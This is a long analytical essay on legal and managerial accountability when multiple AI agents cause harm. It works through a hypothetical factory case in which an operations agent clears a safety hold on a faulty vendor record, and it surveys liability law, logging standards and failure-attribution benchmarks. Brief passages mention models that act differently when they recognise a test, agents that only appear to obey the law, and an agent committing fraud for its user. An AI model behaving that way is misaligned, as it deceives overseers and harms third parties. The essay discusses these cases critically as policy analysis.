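Under every view so far, a company pays, but people gave the operations agent its access and switched off the approval step. Whichever company pays the $10 million, those people may keep their jobs and bonuses and go on working the same way. Supporters of personal accountability therefore want a named owner for each agent, and for each point where one agent or team hands work to another. They want that owner to have the power to stop the work, and to answer for failing to use it.

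Suppose switching off approvals saves the manufacturer $100,000 a year but adds a 2% yearly chance of a $10 million wreck. The expected cost of a wreck is $200,000 a year, so the firm should leave approvals on. But the head of operations collects a $10,000 bonus for faster restarts in 49 years out of 50, and in the other year shareholders and insurers bear the loss. Making the firm liable (the first view) corrects this incentive only if the firm passes some of the consequences down to the head of operations.

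In *The Mills Review* (2026), a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Sheldon Mills says that firms racing to adopt AI may come to see regulatory penalties as worth accepting. A manager who could lose a career is less likely to take that view.

### Three teams and one safety hold

In a large firm, it is hard to say who the owner is. Suppose the purchasing team bought the vendors' agents after checking their price and security, and the operations team built the operations agent. Two years earlier, an access team in the IT department had given operations an account for a scheduling tool that people supervised. The account could change safety holds, and somebody in operations later gave it to the agent.

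Each team can defend what it did, but nobody decided that one unverified record should be enough to start a machine. Purchasing bought products that could not clear a hold, and the access team approved an account that no agent was using. Operations assumed that purchasing had checked how accurate vendor B's records were.

A register with one owner per agent would not have closed this gap, because the step from the parts record to the cleared hold could still have had no owner. A firm also can't name a person for every sub-agent if one task spawns thousands of them. A workable rule might be that whoever owns the orchestrating agent answers for every sub-agent it engages, unless someone else has accepted that job in writing.

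Survey evidence on ownership is thin. According to the AI-governance vendor GLACIS (2026), 72% of firms in the FCA's 2024 survey said executive leadership was accountable for their uses of AI. The FCA and the Bank of England surveyed about 120 financial firms, before agents were common. Executive accountability is also much looser than ownership of each agent, since an executive team can be accountable for everything while none of its members knows that a particular agent exists. Wraight (2026) reports in *Data Quality for AI Governance* that in October 2026 the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

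Singapore's IMDA asks for more detail in its voluntary framework for agentic AI. It says senior decision-makers should set the goals and limits for using agents, product teams should design and monitor them, security staff should protect them, and users should use them responsibly. IMDA also wants firms to require approval before irreversible actions and to audit whether the approvers are really checking, because people tend to stop looking closely at a system that has usually been right.

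Following this advice would probably have kept the approval step switched on, but it might not have fixed the handover. Purchasing and operations could each have filled every role for their own project without making anyone responsible for the step between the two projects.

### A named manager and "reasonable steps"

Britain has a legal model with personal penalties, though it covers only financial firms. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm gives each key area of its business to a named manager, whom a regulator must approve. A Statement of Responsibilities sets out what that manager answers for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but only by proving that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that regulators can also act under their conduct rules,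 which require senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control.

In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many could not get into their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023. He had relied on the main supplier's assurance that it was ready without looking hard enough at the subcontractors that assurance depended on. A manager who takes vendor A's word for the quality of vendor B's AI agent runs a similar risk.

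Neither the FCA nor the PRA thinks firms need a dedicated senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who usually runs technology, and on the chief risk officer. But it doubts that other managers could avoid responsibility by pointing to those two. The head of insurance claims still answers for how the firm treats claimants, even if software now decides the claims.

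It is harder to say how much checking is enough. In an example from Addleshaw Goddard, a manager approves an AI tool that tested well, after being advised that it would sometimes behave unexpectedly. Average processing time falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases customers get the same outcome as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not "personally culpable", but says the point is arguable under the current rules. Approving the tool seems reasonable to me only if the manager also watched for failures. Leaving it running once complaints came in would be much harder to defend.

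In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. According to FIN's *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026), the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England rejected the committee's charge of taking a "wait and see" approach and replied that existing rules already applied. In June, the FCA repeated that it would not write new rules for AI (FOW, 2026).

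Mills's review followed in July. No firm that took part wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, but many wanted to know how to comply as they automated more. Mills sorts uses of AI by the role left to the human. He judges that the regime works well while people use AI as a tool, work alongside it or decide on its recommendations. It becomes harder to apply when AI prepares actions and a person only authorises them. It is hardest to apply when AI acts within set limits and a person only monitors the results, because the manager is still accountable but may struggle to show meaningful control.

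The operations agent worked in that last way, since it cleared routine holds without asking anyone. Mills also warns that when connected systems cross several companies, it is harder to find the source of an error or prove that a manager took reasonable steps. The review recommends that the FCA clarify what those steps are for interconnected systems. Better testing tools and less opaque models might also make the job easier.

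The FCA has since published two sets of guidance. FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), released on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice. According to the Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), it covers governance and accountability, and supervisors are likely to examine firms' use of AI more closely. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

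On 24 November the FCA set out its expectations for AI agents specifically. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. A firm therefore can't excuse itself by saying that a vendor built the agent, but the expectations don't settle how far a manager must look into a system that the vendor won't open to inspection.

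### What directors owe in the United States

American law has no general equivalent for managers, but company directors have a duty of oversight. It is called the Caremark duty after *In re Caremark* (1996), a case in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The court said that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings such problems to their attention.

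The test is hard for plaintiffs to meet. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors are liable only if they completely failed to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. A weak system run in good faith is enough to protect them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The company had followed some food-safety rules, but its board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety.

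If an agent injures a worker at the manufacturer and the board had no way of hearing about machine safety, the case somewhat resembles Blue Bell's. If the board received regular safety reports that never mentioned agents, a claim would probably fail. If the only damage is to the firm's own production line, courts may treat the loss as the result of a bad business risk, as they did when Citigroup's shareholders sued over losses on subprime mortgages.

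In a 2023 case about a McDonald's executive, a Delaware court extended the oversight duty to corporate officers. An officer's duty usually covers only their own area. A chief operating officer who ignored two reports of holds cleared too early would be more exposed to liability than the directors, who might never have seen those reports.

Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any damages normally go to the company rather than to the customers whose goods were ruined. Insurance can also reduce what directors pay themselves. When Boeing's directors settled an oversight claim over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, their insurers paid. The FCA, by contrast, forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their employees.

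### The human nearest the failure

Holding individuals accountable can put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator can absorb the blame, even with little control, and protect the technology and the company behind it.

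In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The charge had some basis, because the driver had been looking away from the road. But Uber had chosen to disable the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and to put only one person in the car.

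At the factory, the obvious person to hold answerable is the production manager, who typed the request. Turning approvals back on could simply make a technician answerable too. If one technician had to approve 200 requests in an eight-hour shift, they would have less than two and a half minutes for each, enough to sign the form but not to open a panel and look at the part.

The best reply is that people's duties should match their authority over design and access. The Court of Appeal in England made a similar distinction in *R v Boal* (1992). The assistant general manager of a London bookshop had been in charge on the day inspectors found serious breaches of fire-safety law. The court quashed his convictions because the statute was aimed at managers with real power over company policy, and he might not have had that power. Britain's main workplace-safety act uses similar wording, so if a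 worker were injured, a senior manager whose neglect contributed to the firm's offence could be prosecuted, but the technician probably could not.

A senior title does not guarantee authority either. A firm could appoint a "head of AI accountability" who has no budget and cannot shut anything down, and that person would take the blame for harm they had little power to prevent. A simple check is whether the owner could have stopped the agent the day before the accident without asking anyone's permission.

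Making a named person answerable has a drawback even when it is the right person. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Treasury Committee seems to have heard evidence that managers' fear of personal liability was slowing the adoption of AI in some areas. Some hesitation is welcome when an agent clears safety holds, but it is mostly wasteful when an agent only drafts meeting notes.

### Blame and candour

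Engineers worry instead that people who expect punishment will leave out details the next team needs. Many software companies follow an incident with a "blameless" postmortem, a written account of its causes and fixes that does not look for a culprit. Google and the online marketplace Etsy did much to popularise the practice. Its supporters assume that most people acted sensibly on what they knew at the time.

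Those details matter a good deal when agents are involved. A log may record that the operations agent used an old account to clear the hold, but not why an engineer gave it that account. Perhaps the proper request took six weeks and the team had a deadline. If the engineer expects to be fired, the company may never learn this, and other teams will go on borrowing accounts.

Yet an entirely blameless system would let the head of operations switch off approvals at ten factories and face no consequences. The firm also cannot promise much secrecy, because claimants in American lawsuits can often obtain a company's internal analysis of an accident. A federal evidence rule stops them from using later repairs to prove negligence, but it does not generally protect the analysis.

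Aviation in the United States has a workable compromise. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the event was a crime or an accident. A firm could similarly protect employees who report mistakes and near misses, while holding owners to duties set in advance, such as reviewing each agent's access every quarter. The owner would answer for skipping a review whether or not anything had gone wrong. Some tension would remain, because an engineer's honest report may reveal that the owner skipped the review.

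### Who answers at the factory

| Person | What they did or left undone | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Production manager | Asked for the line to restart | The request, and anything they knew about the worn part |
| Engineer in operations | Gave the agent an old account | Reporting it honestly, and any deliberate breach of the rules |
| Purchasing lead | Checked only price and security | Not asking how often vendor B's records were wrong |
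| Access manager | Left the old account open | Not reviewing who or what was using it |
| Head of operations | Switched off approvals and let one record clear a hold | The unsafe design of the operations agent |
| Chief operating officer | Gave nobody the step from record to hold | The missing owner |
| Directors | Oversaw the reporting of safety risks | Having no reporting system, or ignoring what it told them |

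The head of operations should answer for more than anyone else, because they had authority over the approvals and the agent's instructions and could have changed either in an afternoon. The access manager's failure was serious but more ordinary, and the purchasing lead might not have known that anyone would rely on the records for safety.

A few emails would change the ranking. If the head of operations had asked for $50,000 to add a second source of parts data, and the chief operating officer had refused and ordered the restarts to continue, most of the responsibility would move to the officer. If the access manager had warned operations about the account and received no reply, the manager would have a good defence, unless they could have closed the account themselves.

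None of these people is likely to have $10 million, so even if any of them lost their jobs, the customers would still have to recover their loss from the manufacturer, the vendors or an insurer.

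## The view that lawsuits after the harm are the wrong main tool

A court can make the manufacturer or a vendor pay the customers $10 million, but usually only long after the accident has ruined their goods. Some critics would rely more on rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Others think American courts handle such claims so badly that the law should depend less on courts. A group of legal scholars wants to give AI agents legal duties of their own. Most of these critics would keep lawsuits in some form, but they object to making them the main way of controlling AI.

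### Rules that apply before the harm

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence should remain the basic rule for claims against AI developers. But *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that fear of such claims gives developers a reason not to find out what is wrong with their products.

A company that tests its product and finds a danger risks bad publicity, so it has some reason not to test. Liability adds another reason, because a victim can use the results to help prove that the product caused the harm. The results can also show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead a court to award punitive damages on top of compensation. Testing can help the company too, as evidence of reasonable care, but the company cannot be sure beforehand whether the results will help it or the victim more.

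Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test and report. Ramakrishnan finds American oversight of AI developers much weaker, even though the public depends on them more heavily. These developers employ most of the leading experts and hold the newest information, so if they stop looking for a danger, there may be nobody else who can find it.

Suppose that if vendor B ran 10,000 trial look-ups, its agent would return the wrong machine's record in five of them. Having run the trial, vendor B could fix the fault, warn buyers and lose some of them, or keep selling with a record on file showing that it knew. If it never runs the trial, a court might still find it careless for not testing, but the customers would have to show that a test would have revealed the fault and led vendor B to act on it. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax this requirement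 when the carelessness is clear, so ignorance is a less reliable defence than it seems.

Ramakrishnan argues that removing the need to prove fault would not solve the problem. A victim would no longer have to show what the company knew, but evidence of bad conduct would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would become even more dangerous to the company, because it would be most of what the victim needed.

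A developer can publish a model's weights or offer the model only through its own servers, which can log how people use it. If a criminal uses the published version, the victims may never be able to prove which model was involved. Under negligence, a court can treat the riskier release as careless in itself. Strict liability does not depend on carelessness, so a developer could reduce its liability by choosing the release that leaves no records.

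Legislators could try to reverse the incentive. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that harmed someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent outside investigators. If the extra damages tripled what vendor B owed, hiding a fault could cost it $30 million instead of $10 million. But vendor B would pay the extra damages only if a victim sued and won. Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties would be enough, especially for harm so large that it would bankrupt the developer anyway. A developer facing ruin might take bigger risks, because only a big success could save it.

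The law could also give a defence to companies that submit to checks. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes a version of this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could opt in to certification by private bodies that government authorises and oversees, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. This would not help vendor B, because nobody misused its agent. A broader defence would protect vendor B, but customers might then recover nothing from a vendor that had found the five errors and sold the agent anyway.

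A narrower rule could leave compensation unchanged but stop victims from using promptly disclosed test results to claim punitive damages. American evidence law already places a similar limit on using repairs made after an accident as evidence. The rule would reduce the legal risk of disclosing test results, though victims could still use them to help prove causation.

All of these fixes need someone to judge whether the company looked hard enough. A duty to disclose known dangers does little about a company that avoids learning of any. Once the law also requires companies to investigate and lets outsiders check, it is close to what Ramakrishnan wants. The reply therefore shows that lawsuits and disclosure can coexist, but mainly by adding the advance rules Ramakrishnan thinks are missing.

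The strength of the effect in AI is uncertain. Ramakrishnan relies on economic reasoning and on experience with toxic substances and other dangerous products, and some of the article's own examples are evidence against the effect. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, which suggests that fear of lawsuits does not always keep companies quiet. The article also cites research showing that private lawsuits helped to start car recalls, so litigation can also reveal dangers.

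The argument is strongest for dangers that only a few developers can study. Ramakrishnan was more favorable to lawsuits in a 2024 newspaper article titled "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", and says the change is because highly dangerous capabilities have since begun to emerge. Vendor B's fault is much more ordinary, and the manufacturer could have found it by comparing a few thousand records with its own machines.

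In the factory, advance rules could require vendor B to publish its error rate before selling records for safety decisions, and require the manufacturer to have a person confirm any release of a hold. Either rule might have prevented the damage to the line. But rules cover only what the people who wrote them anticipated. American workplace-safety rules have long required employers to isolate a machine from its power source while people repair it, and turning it off through the control system isn't enough. That protects the people doing the repair, but it would not stop an agent from restarting a line that nobody had begun to repair. If the goods are ruined despite the rules, the customers still need a lawsuit or an insurer.

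### The case for relying less on tort law

Ball would limit tort law for a different reason, drawn from American history. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he writes that contracts once settled most questions about who bore a loss. In the mid-20th century, judges and scholars such as Roger Traynor and Guido Calabresi expanded liability so that companies would compete to make safer products. Ball regards the result as a failure and sees the same reasoning in today's proposals for AI.

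One of Ball's objections is that juries decide technical questions that experts still dispute. In 2018, a San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to a groundskeeper who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, although the US Environmental Protection Agency considered it an unlikely cause. Appeals cut the award to about $21 million. Ball says the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed with the agency, but the WHO's cancer research arm had classified Roundup's main ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015. The case is a weaker example of the problem than Ball suggests, because the jury had to choose between experts who disagreed.

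He also argues that lawyers target whoever can pay, even if someone else was more to blame. In the factory case, that might make lab C the main target because it had the most money. Most injured people win nothing while a few win fortunes, which Ball, following the writer Peter Huber, compares to a casino. Some vaccine makers left the American market, doctors ordered needless tests to protect themselves, and towns took diving boards out of their swimming pools. Ball admits that the evidence is mixed on how many lives strict liability saved.

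Courts also overrode contracts in which buyers and sellers had already divided the risk. Ball considers this the most important loss, because he thinks contracts are the best way for two parties to share foreseeable risks. But much of the history he recounts concerns strict liability. Claims against AI developers are most likely to be governed by negligence, under which a company that took care is less likely to be held liable.

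Ball opposes complete immunity for AI companies. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), he calls defending the status quo the riskiest course for the industry, because judges could extend liability without waiting for a legislature. He sketches two compromises. Developers could accept a central regulator in exchange for limits on liability, or earn an effective safe harbour by following best practices set by the industry or a standards body.

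Ball is more drawn to a system of contracts that AI agents would negotiate for their users. The agents would estimate the risk of each job and set the terms to match, so a florist would get more generous cover than a hospital. The contracts could include payments to injured outsiders, and legislators could set minimum terms. Participating AI companies would be shielded from tort claims. Ball accepts that this system probably would not be enough for catastrophes.

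Gabriel Weil, a law professor, takes nearly the opposite position. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he answers a *Lawfare* article by Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who would probably have chosen regulation over liability if they could have only one. Weil mainly argues that liability deals directly with the main problem of advanced AI, which is that developers create risks that fall on other people. A developer that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to reduce it even where no regulator has written a rule. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he adds that a proposed federal ban on state AI rules threatened to remove emerging forms of accountability and put nothing in their place.

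The best answer to Ball, which a reader gave in the exchange below the second essay, is that contracts do not protect people who never signed one. If a careless developer injures a bystander and the law gives the bystander no claim, the bystander bears the loss, although only the developer could have spent more on safety. The reader also objected that Ball's safe harbour would let an industry with money at stake set its own limit on liability. At present, a company can offer its compliance with industry standards as evidence of care, but a jury may decide that the standards were too low.

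Ball replied that contracts can cover some harm to outsiders and that he suspected the remaining cases were fairly rare. He also cited research that casts doubt on whether liability makes companies safer. That research would weaken Weil's argument about incentives, but an injured bystander would still need compensation. The high cost of lawsuits does not clearly support Ball's position either, because it hurts a victim with little money more than it hurts a developer.

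Ball's contracts would help the manufacturer most when it bears the $10 million loss itself. Vendor B's agent might quote $1,000 a month for records used in stock planning and $20,000 for records that can lift a safety hold. At $20,000, the manufacturer would probably have sent a technician to look at the part. The customers would do worse if the contract capped payments to outsiders at $2 million and the shield blocked any further claim against vendor B, because they would have to recover the other $8 million from the manufacturer.

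Injured workers could lose even more. Where the law bars workers from suing their employer, shielding suppliers from lawsuits would leave only workers' compensation, unless legislators made an exception.

### Duties for the agents themselves

Some harms are hard to address through either rules for companies or ordinary lawsuits. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an agent that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. Fraud requires someone who intended to deceive, and no human did. The developer may have carelessly failed to test for such behaviour, but negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss. Respondeat superior doesn't make the user liable either, because a program that owes no duties cannot commit a wrong.

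In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties but no rights. They call such an agent a "legal actor" to distinguish it from a legal person such as a company, which can own property and sue. A court could then say that the agent had committed fraud, and ask which human or company should answer for it. Ayres and Balkin's presumption that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions would serve much of the same purpose without giving the program duties.

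The proposal is mainly about how developers build agents. A law-following agent would serve its user but refuse to break important laws, even when ordered to. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so benefits its user and the agent is likely to get away with it. They would first have agents follow central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. They think the case for requiring such agents by law is strongest in government, where legal immunities often block lawsuits, and are unsure when to require them elsewhere.

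An AI agent owns nothing, so it cannot pay damages. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest liability and fines for people and companies that develop, possess or use "AI henchmen", meaning agents that would break the law for the people they serve. In high-stakes settings, they would also require deployers to prove that an agent follows the law before putting it to use. They present this as a supplement to companies' liability for their agents.

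*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) goes further, proposing that an AI agent could have its own fund, filled from its revenue or computing budget. It cites investment funds in Spain and Britain that are not legal persons but hold their own assets and can face claims or penalties. A regulator could refuse to authorise the agent until it passed a legal-compliance test. Victims would claim against the fund, and the company behind the agent would not automatically be liable for anything the fund could not cover.

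This is why critics fear that legal status for agents would protect companies. If vendor B put $500,000 into its agent's fund, the customers could recover 5% of their $10 million loss while vendor B kept its past profits. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. The objection applies to separate funds with limited liability, but it is much weaker against O'Keefe and colleagues' version, which leaves the companies' own liability in place.

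*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a comparable arrangement in Roman law. Enslaved people had no legal personhood, but a master could give one of them a fund, the *peculium*, to manage in business. The master was fully liable for deals the enslaved person made on the master's orders, but liable only up to the fund's value for deals that merely related to managing it. The comparison applies only to how the law limited masters' liability, since enslaved people were human beings and software is not.

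If the Roman rule applied to agents, much would depend on what counts as an order. The production manager ordered a restart, but nobody ordered the agent to trust one record. If a court decided that the order covered only the restart, the manufacturer could limit its loss to what it had put into the agent's fund, which would reward vague instructions. The Roman rules that Mukherjee and Chang describe also concerned business deals, so they are a better guide to an agent that buys too much steel than to one that wrecks a customer's goods.

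Legal status may be more useful for an agent with no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares such agents to ships, which authorities can seize and claimants can sue directly under maritime law. Unlike a ship, though, a seized copy of an agent may be worth almost nothing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would instead require every agent to have a registered owner. An agent that lost its owner would lose its credentials, and other systems in the scheme would then block it. Every agent in the factory case has a company behind it, so the manufacturer's customers don't need a new kind of defendant.

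Mukherjee and Chang reject personhood for AI and would use an agent's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. In their example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent creates several sub-agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user's request was too general to make the user clearly responsible. Mukherjee and Chang would have a court examine the agent's goals, its ability to predict results and its safeguards as stand-ins for intent, foresight and care. The court would then work out how each person and company shaped the chain.

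Ramakrishnan suggests another way to fill the gap without suing the agent. Courts could require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional wrong or a crime if a human did it. If an agent did such a thing, a jury could infer from that behaviour alone that the developer had been careless.

The proposal assumes that developers can tell whether an agent really follows the law. Hernandez Delgado doubts they can, citing experiments in which models behaved well when they recognised a test and differently when they did not. If passing a test reduced liability, a company might be rewarded for an agent that only appeared to obey. An agent might also follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Getting it to respect the purpose requires much of the same judgement as teaching it human values, which the proposal was meant to make less necessary.

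At the factory, a law-following agent might have refused to clear the hold if it recognised that this would break a safety rule. But if the rule allowed a restart once the part had been replaced, the agent would have relied on the false record and cleared the hold without recognising any violation. A court would then have to decide whether the agent had been careless to trust vendor B. Ramakrishnan thinks that question distracts from whether the people who set up the system were careful. If a model gives deadly advice about mushrooms because its developer connected it to a bad database, the developer's care should be examined rather than the model's. The equivalent question at the factory is why the operations team let a single outside record lift a safety hold.

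## Can anyone establish which agent caused the harm?

To divide the customers' $10 million by fault, a court has to find out which agent did what, on whose instruction and with what information. If vendor B's agent returned the wrong record, vendor B may owe a share. If it returned the right record and the operations agent misread it, vendor B probably owes nothing. The customers need much less evidence under a rule that makes the manufacturer answer for every agent it uses, because they only have to show that its line started when it should have stayed off. The case for making one party answer for the whole chain is therefore stronger when the chain is harder to reconstruct.

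Such a rule partly postpones the problem. Once the manufacturer has paid, it will want money back from the vendors and will have to prove what their agents did. But the uncertainty then falls on companies that chose to do business together and could have agreed on what to record, which the customers had no chance to do.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, warns that there may be no traceable causal link between a decision and any particular human. Burgess would hold responsible whoever accepts an output and acts on it, because they could have refused it. This rule requires little tracing. At the factory, the operations agent accepted vendor B's record, so the manufacturer, which owns that agent, would be responsible. Burgess adds that negligence by the output's supplier might shift the balance of blame, but proving that negligence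 would require tracing the chain.

### What a log has to hold at each handover

For each handover, investigators need to know who gave the instruction and for which task, what authority came with it, exactly what the receiving agent got, and what it sent back. In the parts look-up, the key fact is the machine number in the operations agent's request. If the log contains only outputs, investigators can see that vendor B's agent returned the wrong machine's record, but not whether the operations agent had asked for the wrong machine.

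*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such gaps matter, using complete logs of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Given the full logs, an AI tool identified the responsible agent in 66% of cases and the responsible step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%.

A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. *Auditable Agents* allows for three results when an auditor compares a log with a rule: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or nobody can tell. Suppose the manufacturer requires a supervisor's approval before an agent clears certain holds. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent complied, however many other events it lists.

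Firms usually can't trace a delegation chain because each log records only the immediate caller. Vendor B's log shows a request from the operations agent at 14:02, and the operations agent's log shows a task from the orchestrating agent. If the operations agent was handling thirty tasks that afternoon, neither log shows whether the 14:02 request came from the production manager's task or one of the other twenty-nine. A task number that every agent passes on would solve this.

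### Measuring the gap in a ten-action log

*Auditable Agents* defines two measures of how much of a chain an auditor can recover. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the auditor can recover the whole chain, from the agent that acted back to the person who started the task. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties the auditor can recover per action, counting back from the agent that acted. The table applies both measures to a possible log from the factory, in which each entry names only the agent that acted and its immediate caller.

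| Action | Full chain | Parties in the chain | Parties recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Orchestrating agent reads the fault report | Orchestrating agent, manager | 2 | 2 |
| 2. Orchestrating agent hands over maintenance planning | Orchestrating agent, manager | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Operations agent reads the maintenance schedule | Operations agent, orchestrating agent, manager | 3 | 2 |
| 4. Operations agent checks the hold | Same as action 3 | 3 | 2 |
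| 5. Operations agent requests the parts record | Same as action 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6. Vendor B's agent searches its database | Vendor B's agent, operations agent, orchestrating agent, manager | 4 | 2 |
| 7. Vendor B's agent returns a record | Same as action 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 8. Operations agent clears the hold | Same as action 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 9. Operations agent reports that the line is ready | Same as action 3 | 3 | 2 |
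| 10. Orchestrating agent starts the line | Orchestrating agent, manager | 2 | 2 |

Only actions 1, 2 and 10 have a complete chain, so attribution completeness is 30% (3 ÷ 10). Chain depth is 2.0 (20 ÷ 10), compared with 2.9 (29 ÷ 10) for a perfect log. The chains behind the wrong record and the cleared hold are both incomplete, despite the fairly high chain depth.

If the operations team added the manager's task number to its log, five more chains would be complete, raising completeness to 80% and depth to 2.5. Reaching 100% and 2.9 would also require vendor B to record the number, and it may see little benefit in making its own mistakes easier to trace.

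Neither measure covers what the agents told each other. A log could score 100% and still leave out the parts record itself. Both measures also give reading a fault report the same weight as clearing a safety hold.

A court also has to trust the log, but the manufacturer holds most of it and is a defendant. *Auditable Agents* ranks logs by how well they are protected. Unprotected logs rank lowest, followed by logs that nobody can delete from or reorder, then logs whose entries are mathematically linked so that a change to one shows up in the rest, and finally digitally signed logs that an outsider can verify. Signing a log after the accident doesn't prove that nobody altered it before it was signed. Good protection adds little delay. A tool by some of the same researchers, which checks each action before it runs and signs the record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. However, the tool was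 less reliable at recording the chain of instructions behind an action than at recording which agent took it.

### How well can software find the culprit?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions that required web searches and other tools. Three experts marked the decisive error in each, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Language models then read the logs and tried to find that error. At best, they identified the correct agent in 53.5% of cases and the correct step in 14.2%.

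Researchers have since tried longer logs, newer models and specially trained tools. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps each. Its method shortlists suspicious steps, then checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six leading models could find an agent's first mistake in long software and computer-use runs.

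*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on part of Who&When. The test covered only 28 failures from a hand-built system and 63 from automatically generated ones, so one case in the smaller group changes the score by almost four percentage points. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traced how errors spread and used a model to judge whether fixing each suspected step would have prevented the task from failing. This method beat the previous best step-level scores on Who&When by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points.

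Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program on labelled failures and tested it on errors that researchers had planted and on errors that arose naturally.

| Test | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When, 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, LongRCA, all cases | 1,140 | 51.1% | 24.1% |
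| LongRCA subset, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, best of six models | Long single-agent runs | Not tested | 26.8% software, 32.3% computer use |
| Zheng and colleagues, hand-built system | 28 | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, generated systems | 63 | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Duan and colleagues, natural errors | 218 | Not tested | 27.1% |
| Duan and colleagues, planted errors | 6,257 | 85.1% | 90.9% |

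The table's scores for Zheng and colleagues are the best in each column, and they come from different models. The drop from 90.9% on planted errors to 27.1% on natural ones is a good reason to distrust vendors that advertise tools tested only on planted errors. Duan and colleagues also tried their program on kinds of agent system it had not seen in training. Even with planted errors, it found the right step in 49.0% of cases, while choosing the last step every time would have scored 49.4%. This is a bad sign for chains that agents assemble during a job, since each new combination may be unfamiliar to the program.

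### What the scores would mean in court

A civil claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. For natural errors in long logs, a tool that names the exact step is more likely wrong than right. Its scores for naming the agent are mostly above 50%, but these are averages over many cases and don't give the probability that it's right in a particular case. Some agents also cause more failures than others, which makes it easier to guess the agent at fault. In *LongRCA Bench*, always naming the role most often at fault in each group of tasks would have scored 40.3%, against 51.1% for the best method.

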